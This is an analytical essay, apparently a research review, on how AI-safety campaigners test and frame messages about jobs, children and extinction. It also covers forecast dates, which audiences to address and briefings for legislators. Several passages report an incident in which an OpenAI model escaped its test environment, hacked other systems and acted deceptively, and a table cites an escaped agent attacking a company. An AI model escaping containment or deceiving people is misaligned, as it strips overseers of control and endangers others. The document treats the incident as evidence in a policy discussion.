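score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 0.2. A score of zero means that people chose the message as best and as worst equally often.

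This method avoids the problem that many people rate everything highly in ordinary ratings, but its scores are only relative. Every question has a winner and a loser, so some message must come last even if all 18 would persuade people. A message's score would also fall if the researchers replaced a weak competing message with a strong one.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

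Each theme had only three messages, so one that did badly could pull down the average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero. A different set of messages about existential risk might also have scored higher. The result for children depends less on wording, because all three messages about children did about equally well.

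Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about inequality and mental health, which are already problems today. The scores therefore don't show a simple preference for messages about harm that is already happening. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security helped the weapons messages.

### Responses by age and parenthood

People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Most people of that age have retired, so they were probably not worrying about their own work. They may have been thinking of their children's careers or of their grandchildren, as the theory of concern for descendants would predict. People without children also responded to the children theme, which they ranked second.

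These results also don't show that older people are easier to mobilise, because the scores measure how strongly a group prefers some messages to others. A group of committed activists and a group of people who would never sign anything could produce the same scores.

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call existential risk the lowest theme in every group. Young people would lose the most years of life in a catastrophe, so their ranking might reflect self-interest. But if the sample matched the adult population, it included only about 120 people of that age, too few for a firm conclusion.

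Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

They also point to Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, despite several prominent warnings. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose as well. But a campaign message about children in general may have much less effect than the death of a real boy.

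Even the theme with the highest score may not produce much political action. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Extinction warnings can still change opinions

A message that does worse than others in a test can still affect the people who read it. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) describes three online experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

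Hoes and Gilardi tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. A small distraction could still have gone unnoticed. If each experiment divided about 3,600 people equally among four groups, it would usually miss a fall in concern of less than about 0.13 standard deviations.

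Many readers in the experiments evidently took the headlines seriously enough to become more concerned, which is also evidence against the idea that most people dismiss warnings of extinction. But concern does not always lead people to support a law, and it did not in the timeline experiment.

An experiment with 1,200 Americans tested how fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk from AI affected support for policies, compared with a control condition. The fearful appeal increased perceived risk the most. All three appeals increased support for regulation, and the hopeful appeal increased it the most, partly because it made people think regulation would work. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

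Warnings about extinction can therefore increase support for precaution, at least right after people read them. The hopeful appeal's success also fits the evidence that people care less about a future danger when they doubt that anyone can prevent it. A frightening message may convince people that the danger is real but leave them thinking no law could stop it.

The differences between the tones are less certain. With about 300 people in each of four groups, the experiment would usually detect a gap between hope and fear only if it was at least 0.23 standard deviations. The experiment also used only one article for each tone, so the hopeful article may have worked better for a reason other than its tone, such as a clearer account of what governments could do.

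### Using a real incident

For people who regard AI catastrophe as science fiction, evidence that it could happen may matter more than tone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their reactions from moment to moment as they listen to a script.

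The scripts moved from present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, to future catastrophes and then to possible laws. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

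The incident gave participants a reason to think a catastrophe was possible, rather than telling them it would come soon. Their reaction suggests that disbelief can be a bigger obstacle than distance in time. It also fits Toby Ord's expectation that people will understand the danger more easily when they can see what existing systems do.

However, the two rounds were not a randomised experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sound like a Hollywood film. Focus groups are also small, and participants can influence one another. The incident may well explain the difference between the rounds, but the tests do not measure the size of its effect.

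In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people of the risk of extinction to win their support for testing. But the six policies did not include a pause or a ban, which people might accept only if they feared a catastrophe.

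Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently. Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development. Participants doubted the benefits it promised, including better health and longer lives. Their doubt matters for the theory that old or ill people will oppose delay because they hope for new treatments, since they would first have to believe that AI will provide them.

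FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also recommends real examples, and advises campaigners to describe the harm AI is already doing to communities, especially marginalised ones. The aim is for people to see AI as a matter of social justice that requires policy change. The Hugging Face incident gives more support to a warning about catastrophe, because it showed what a system could do if it escaped human control.

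### A British trial of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The lab wanted to study action as well as opinion, so after participants read about harms from AI, it measured how willing they were to act.

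The trial and the Seismic Foundation's test had only a few themes in common, but in both of them jobs did better than extinction.

| Harm | British trial, index of willingness to act | American best-and-worst test |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | Not tested |
| Job loss | 58 | Highest |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested |
| Harm to children | No separate score | High |
| Extinction | 14 | Lowest |

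Environmental harm had the highest score, exactly 100, so the lab probably set its result at 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, the scores do not mean that everyone would act against environmental harm or that 14% of people would act against extinction.

The index scores also don't show how large the differences between messages were. Suppose that zero on the index means no effect. Scores of 100 for environmental harm and 14 for extinction could then mean that reading about environmental harm raised willingness to act by 20 percentage points, while reading about extinction raised it by about three. The same scores could also mean increases of five points and less than one point. The choice of message would be important only in the first case.

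The post links action to anger, a sense that the harm is happening now, and concern for other people. Environmental harm could involve all three. For example, a family living near a data centre may blame it for higher electricity bills, and their neighbours will have the same complaint. Extinction has no victims yet, and many people doubt it will ever happen.

The link with timing is the closest this trial comes to supporting the claim that nearness leads people to act. But people may also find present harms easier to believe in and to blame on someone. Unless the researchers varied the date of a single harm, they could not separate the effect of timing from these other differences.

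The role of anger is also uncertain. In *Change is an emotional state of mind* (2018), an experiment with online petitions that were not about AI, hostile wording made readers angrier and more anxious. Anxiety increased action related to the petition, but anger did not have the effect expected from earlier research.

More than a quarter of participants in the British trial, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is stronger evidence of action than a stated intention. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only about 3% signed a petition. The ease of signing may explain part of the difference.

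The total number of signatures in the trial doesn't show which message led people to sign. An overall rate of 25% could mean that 25% signed in every group, so the choice of harm made no difference, or that 40% signed in half of the groups and 10% in the other half, so the choice mattered a great deal. Some people would also have signed without reading any message.

Social Change Lab planned to divide each national sample among eight conditions, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors pay for projects. If the trial kept that design, each condition had about 430 people. With an average signing rate of 25%, the lab would usually detect only differences of at least eight percentage points between two conditions. The lab also acknowledged in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled study may fail to mobilise people outside it.

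The LessWrong post is not entirely reliable on other research. Its writer lists the lack of a hero or victim as the third psychological barrier identified by Trippenbach and colleagues, but they wrote about the lack of personal experience. The writer also reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, who also cite the Seismic Foundation's research, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The post's account of the trial therefore deserves some caution, especially on the size of effects.

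### Preference, support and action

A campaigner who wants a law needs to know which message gets people to act in support of it. The studies measure different outcomes, and the table lists these outcomes from the least to the most useful for learning this.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Choices of the best and worst messages | Which messages people prefer |
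| Engagious | Reactions to a script and discussion | Which arguments seem plausible, without a randomised comparison |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern after reading headlines | Whether a message changes concern |
| Fear and hope experiment | Perceived risk and policy support | Whether a message changes support |
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act and petition signing | Whether a message changes action, if signing rates are compared between groups |

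How much people like a message is a poor guide to how well it persuades them, because people often like messages that match what they already believe. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so many will find a warning about jobs compelling without changing their minds. A warning about extinction might put off most readers but still change more opinions, by persuading a few who had never considered the danger.

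Support is closer to what campaigners want, but they also need to know which policy people support. Someone moved by a message about jobs may want retraining or a basic income, while a parent worried about chatbots may want age limits. Both might sign a petition for "AI regulation" even if neither cares about testing the most powerful systems.

Signing takes less effort than attending a meeting and does not commit the signer to voting differently. The effect of a single message may also fade, so researchers could learn more by contacting participants a month later to ask whether they had written to a legislator or still supported the policy.

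### Several differences at once

The main objection to using these tests as evidence about time is that an extinction message differs from a jobs message in other ways besides timing. Someone who doesn't discount future harms at all could still prefer the warning about jobs because she thinks extinction is very unlikely, finds it hard to picture, or thinks a petition could do nothing about it.

| Feature | Harm to a child from a chatbot | Job loss | Human extinction |
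|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | A particular child | Workers, perhaps including the reader | Everyone |
| Date | Has already happened | Now or in the coming years | Later, often with no date |
| Probability | Known to be possible | Many people expect it | Most people doubt it |
| Vividness | Easy to picture | Familiar from ordinary life | Familiar mainly from films |
| Type of harm | Injury or death | Loss of income and status | Death of everyone and loss of all later generations |

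A single comparison between two messages measures only the combined effect of all these differences, so a weak result for extinction does not prove that people discount the future. Discounting might account for most of the effect or none of it.

The same problem affects comparisons of real campaigns. The LessWrong post contrasts a London protest about extinction risk in February 2026, which attracted about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gained more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than attending a march. The petitioners were also opposing a local project they could realistically stop, while no single authority could grant the marchers what they wanted.

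Researchers could separate some of these differences by describing one kind of disaster and randomly varying its details. For example, a message could describe an AI system disabling a country's hospitals in 2030 or 2060, with deaths in the reader's region or far away, and a probability of 1% or 10%. Each comparison would use the whole sample, with half of the participants seeing each version of a detail. With as many people as the British trial, researchers would usually detect an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations for each detail, or five percentage points on an evenly split question. They could not vary every detail in messages about extinction, because an extinction cannot have already happened or kill only strangers.

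Campaigners can reply that they don't need to separate these details, because the public sees whole messages. If a warning about jobs wins more support for mandatory testing than a warning about extinction, a campaign for testing has a reason to use it, whichever detail is responsible. A test that removed every other difference between the messages might even mislead campaigners, because it would compare messages that no campaign would use.

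This is a good reply when the choice is between finished messages and the test measures the outcome the campaign wants. It is less helpful to a campaigner who wants to improve a message. If warnings of extinction fail because people think them far-fetched, an account of a real incident might help, but an earlier date could make the warnings even less believable. If they fail because people think nothing can be done, the message needs to include a credible policy. Adding "by 2030" would address the problem only if the warnings fail because extinction seems too far in the future.

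## What advocates can infer about dates and audiences

Campaigners for AI safety laws must decide whether to give a date for the harm, who to say it would affect, whether to lead with present or catastrophic harm, and whether to address the public or legislators. Little of the advice they hear on these decisions is *supported*, meaning that experiments or several good polls bear on it directly. The rest is either *plausible*, meaning that it rests on indirect evidence or argument, or *untested*, meaning that nobody has checked it.

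### Whether to give a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate coding and AI research by 2027 and, in one ending, kill everyone by mid-2030. The scenario attracted enough attention that the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post covered a later change to the group's forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the group's blog.

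It is hard to say how much of this attention came from the date, because AI 2027 is also a detailed story. Detail makes a forecast easier to picture but less likely to come true. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of being entirely right. Eli Lifland, another co-author, acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any particular goal the story gives its AI is unlikely to be right.

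The scenario's forecast of how important the public would consider AI has been less accurate than its forecast of technical progress. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their biggest error was in forecasting public salience, which had not risen at all in the survey they were using to measure it.

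The forecasters have changed their dates several times. The table gives their median dates for AGI, by which they thought it had a 50% chance of existing. The first two rows come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The third applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported after coding agents improved faster than the forecasters had expected.

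| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026 their dates moved slightly earlier again.

The press treated the first change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, contrasted 2027 with a new forecast of the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously. Lifland and colleagues reply that they were never confident about 2027. It was their most likely single year, but several newspapers compared it with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. The forecasters admit they had not reported their old medians prominently.

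So far this evidence only covers revising a predicted date before it passes. Kokotajlo could still reach senators eight months after the headlines, so the revision did not end the group's access, though nobody knows whether the group lost other invitations because of it. The harder test will come at the end of 2027 if AGI has not arrived.

Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) recounts that seven prominent figures wrote in 2017 that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. When such a deadline passes, climate campaigners can say it is too late, which discourages people, or set a new date, which people may not believe.

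In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues trace the "12 years" deadline to a 2018 estimate by the UN's climate science panel that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines turned the early end of that range into a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. They accept that this probably increased the sense of urgency, but they expect people to become cynical if the disaster has not happened by then. They also warn that policy-makers may look for ways to extend a deadline instead of meeting it, and that politicians could use an emergency to justify drastic measures the campaigners never wanted.

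All three problems could affect AI. People can extend an AI deadline by redefining AGI. A government that believes AGI will arrive by 2030 may decide to build it before a rival does, so an early date is an argument for racing as well as for caution.

Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline*, finds these arguments unconvincing and points out that climate negotiations and protest movements already depend on a temperature target. Neither side tested its claims. Research on weather warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms, but Dow and Cutter (1998) found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether coastal residents evacuated before a hurricane. People also receive weather warnings often enough to learn how reliable they are, which is not true of forecasts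 of AGI.

Whether adding "by 2030" to a message increases support for safety rules is untested, and the experiment on job loss gives no reason to expect that it would. There is also a considerable risk that the date will be wrong. In January 2026 even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early, thought there was about an even chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2030. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page uses the safer wording that superintelligence "could arrive before 2030". That can remain true even if nothing happens by then, but readers may still remember it as a firm prediction.

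A range of dates with a stated probability is more honest than a single date, and would plausibly also protect a campaign's credibility. Campaigners should also say that the forecast assumes no law slows AI, because such a law will make an early forecast wrong. Without that condition, critics could cite a successful pause as proof that the warning was false. The AI Futures Project, for example, now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible.

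Honesty also rules out choosing a date because it polls well. A campaigner who thinks AGI will probably arrive in the 2040s should not tell voters it will arrive in 2030, even if that date wins more signatures. She can say 2030 is possible if she also says how likely she thinks it is.

### Policies that hold on any timeline

Campaigners can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for policies that would be worth having whenever dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a policy prevents 100 units of harm if it is in force when dangerous AI arrives, and costs one unit a year until then. Ignoring discounting, it is worth having if dangerous AI arrives within a century. If it costs 20 units a year, it is worth having only if dangerous AI arrives within five years.

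Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a regulator with technical staff all cost little enough to resemble the first policy, and they address harms that already exist. Preparation for an international agreement may belong with them, since negotiators need years and governments can stop preparing without losing much. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability advances and prepare ways to verify compliance. IFP's stated aim is to create option value, so that governments could act later if they needed to.

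Some campaigners argue, less convincingly, that the case for a pause also holds on any timeline because it does not depend on exactly how capable today's systems are. A pause is expensive for every year it lasts, and Bostrom's argument that safety research will go fastest once AGI is possible implies that the timing of a pause matters a great deal. A law that halts development when a system fails a particular safety test is easier to defend, because it contains no date and would have the same effect in 2028 or 2048.

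Asking for policies that would be useful whenever AI arrives is plausible advice for advocates. The case for these policies is good, but nobody has tested whether saying "we need this whenever AI arrives" persuades people better than giving a date. It could easily persuade them less, since people can keep postponing a law that is useful at any time.

### Whose harm to name

Messages about children do well when people choose between messages, and older people with adult children respond to them strongly. But no one has tested whether naming children increases support for AI safety rules. The climate letters from parents' own children increased empathy without increasing support, which is a reason for caution. Most Americans already agree that AI may harm future generations, so a message that only repeats this gives them little new information.

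In several polls, older voters were at least as favourable to binding AI rules as younger ones, so advocates have reason not to assume that older people have too little time left to care. The reason for this support is unknown. Telling a 75-year-old that she might die in the catastrophe would appeal to a different motive than telling her that her grandchildren might, and no researcher has compared the two messages for AI.

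Opponents of delay can also point to living victims, such as a patient who needs a treatment that AI might discover. That patient's death would be easier to picture than an extinction. AI developers have already connected their work with medicine. An OpenAI Foundation announcement, quoted in Zvi's *AI #161 Part 2*, refers to a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The foundation was describing its grants, not arguing against regulation, but opponents of delay could easily use the promise of cures to argue that people would die waiting for them.

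Campaigners should take this appeal seriously because delaying AI could lead to deaths, particularly among older people. About 2% of 70-year-old Americans die each year. As a rough upper limit, if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lower a 70-year-old's chance of survival by about two percentage points. A year of testing would still improve her chances if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than two points. A ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by far more.

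The appeal therefore has little force against a few months of safety testing but considerable force against a long, general pause. A ban on superintelligence alone might still let researchers use narrower systems to design drugs, and campaigners can say so if the proposed law allows it. Campaigners whose own policy would delay treatments need to admit this to be honest, though whether the admission helps persuade people is untested.

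The same standard applies to naming children or any other group. A campaigner who worries about extinction can truthfully say it would kill the listener's children. She should not suggest that children are in more danger than others if she thinks everyone is in equal danger, or present a possible death as certain.

### Whether to lead with present or catastrophic harm

Warnings about jobs, children and the environment have usually done better than warnings about extinction. People who favour starting with concrete harms also argue that a narrow problem can lead to a broad law. Concern about what children saw on social media helped produce Britain's Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator powers over many other kinds of content. Testing, incident reporting and independent oversight could protect children from chatbots and also help control much more dangerous systems.

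The main reply is that people may get exactly the law they asked for. Anger about a data centre's noise gives someone no reason to care whether the company trains a dangerous model in the next county. The effects in the table are judgements about typical laws, and the effects of any particular law would depend heavily on its details.

| Present harm | What public pressure might produce | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
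|---|---|---|
| Noise and higher electricity bills near a data centre | A refusal of planning permission | Small if the company builds elsewhere |
| Harm to a child from a chatbot | Age limits and duties to protect young users | Small unless the law also requires testing of the underlying model |
| Job loss | Retraining, a basic income or an automation tax | Small, though a high tax might slow development |
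| An AI agent that escapes a test and attacks a company | Incident reports, security standards and outside testing | Potentially large, because a similar failure in a stronger system could be catastrophic |

Laws about jobs or chatbots could make catastrophe harder to prevent if politicians then felt they had dealt with AI. But local opposition to data centres might limit the supply of computing power if it spread to enough places. Nobody has measured how often a campaign about a present harm leads to rules for the most powerful systems.

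The most promising present harms for advocates to cite are those with the same cause as the feared catastrophe. For example, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, helped convince people in focus groups that future dangers were real. It also caught the attention of Congress. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response. Semafor reported that agreement was growing behind the scenes on a bipartisan Senate bill, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was gathering experts to brief both parties on the recent incidents.

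The advice to lead with incidents of this kind is plausible but unsupported, because the evidence comes from focus groups, and senators might have become interested in AI that autumn anyway. No experiment has compared messages that start with a present harm and move to catastrophe with messages that do the reverse.

A campaigner can honestly start with a concrete harm if they care about it and say what the proposed law is for. It would be misleading to collect signatures against harmful chatbots and present them to a minister as support for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories would probably object, and the minister would have good reason to ignore the next petition.

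### Whether to address the public or legislators

Legislators may respond to warnings of extinction better than the public does. ControlAI has briefed them on this danger since late 2024. García Martínez (2025), a member of its staff, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the British parliamentarians she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign. The campaign's statement acknowledged that AI poses an extinction risk and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

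García Martínez began by showing parliamentarians a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of AI companies said AI could cause extinction, and let them read the names instead of arguing the point herself. About 80% to 85% of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one politician's aide told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She found that examples of worrying behaviour by real systems helped, and joked that a robot doing a backflip showed people what was coming better than a polished pitch did.

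The campaign grew quickly. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts more than 110 British supporters, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada's parliament. Its campaign page now shows over 125 supporters in Britain and over 30 in Canada. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that 11 MPs from three parties also sponsored an amendment to create binding powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk.

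These results come mostly from the organisation that ran the campaign, and the campaign had no control group. Parliamentarians who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the message than those who decline. They also talked for about 45 minutes and could ask questions, while members of the public in message tests read a short text. A voter might respond just as well to a similar conversation and a list of famous signatories. The evidence shows that warnings of extinction can win support from some legislators, but not that legislators as a group respond differently from other people.

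Signing also carries less electoral risk for some of them than for others. Just over a third of the people in the first round of briefings were MPs, or about 25 of the 650 in the House of Commons. Many of the rest sat in the House of Lords, whose members don't face election.

The government has been harder to persuade. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. As Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Backbenchers can draw attention to an issue but can seldom pass a law the government opposes.

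It is plausible that advocates should brief legislators directly about catastrophe, but these briefings do not replace public campaigning. García Martínez showed parliamentarians a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. ControlAI attributes its supporters' backing partly to the thousands of messages they received from the public. According to the Effective Altruism Forum assessment, ControlAI's mailing list has over 200,000 people, a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, or roughly one for every five of them. Sending an email demands much more of people than answering a poll.

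### Whether support is the obstacle

Since 86% of Americans already favour independent safety standards, increasing support may achieve little. Raising the figure to 90% would add only about a twentieth to the number of supporters. If existing supporters gave AI twice as much weight when they voted, their views would have twice the influence. It is therefore plausible that such popular rules have not become law because voters give AI little weight.

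Few people name AI as the country's most important problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a comment listed among the key factors puts all technology issues together below 0.5%, compared with 14% for immigration and 9% for inflation. The site's forecasters expect almost 12% of Americans to name AI or advancing technology in January 2028. That would be a large rise, and they might be as wrong about it as AI 2027 was.

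Congress's priorities have reflected this. In September 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted an observer as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports.

Advocates face obstacles besides low salience. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim expected one American bill to fail because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were sceptical of it. Stronger public demand might overcome that reluctance, or it might give each party more reason to claim the issue and block the other's bill. Companies also lobby against rules that would slow them down, and voters who support "regulation" disagree about whether it should mean testing or a ban.

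No one has tested whether an early date would make people care more about AI. The usual measures of support would not detect this effect, so an experiment could show no change in support even if the effect were real. Researchers could test for it by asking participants to rank AI against other issues.

### Whether opinion will change once AGI is evident

Some people in AI safety think all of this evidence will soon be out of date. In their view, most poll respondents picture a chatbot, not an independent agent more intelligent than they are. Once they see such an agent, their opinions could change within weeks, as public opinion did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If so, a message's failure in 2024 or 2026 would be weak evidence of what the public will demand later.

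This is plausible, and focus groups' reactions to the Hugging Face incident give it some support. But AI has already advanced a great deal without a comparable change. In Gallup's polls, about as many Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2026 as in 2023. People may get used to each new system before the next one arrives. If AGI comes suddenly, there may be little time to pass a law. Sudden alarm could also produce a badly written law, or a demand to build AGI before China does.

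Advocates can prepare for such a moment without knowing when it will come. They can draft laws, get to know legislators in several parties, and agree which incidents should trigger which measures. Like the other policies that make sense on any timeline, this preparation is plausible advice because it would be useful whether a serious incident happened in 2027 or the public became alarmed only in the 2040s.
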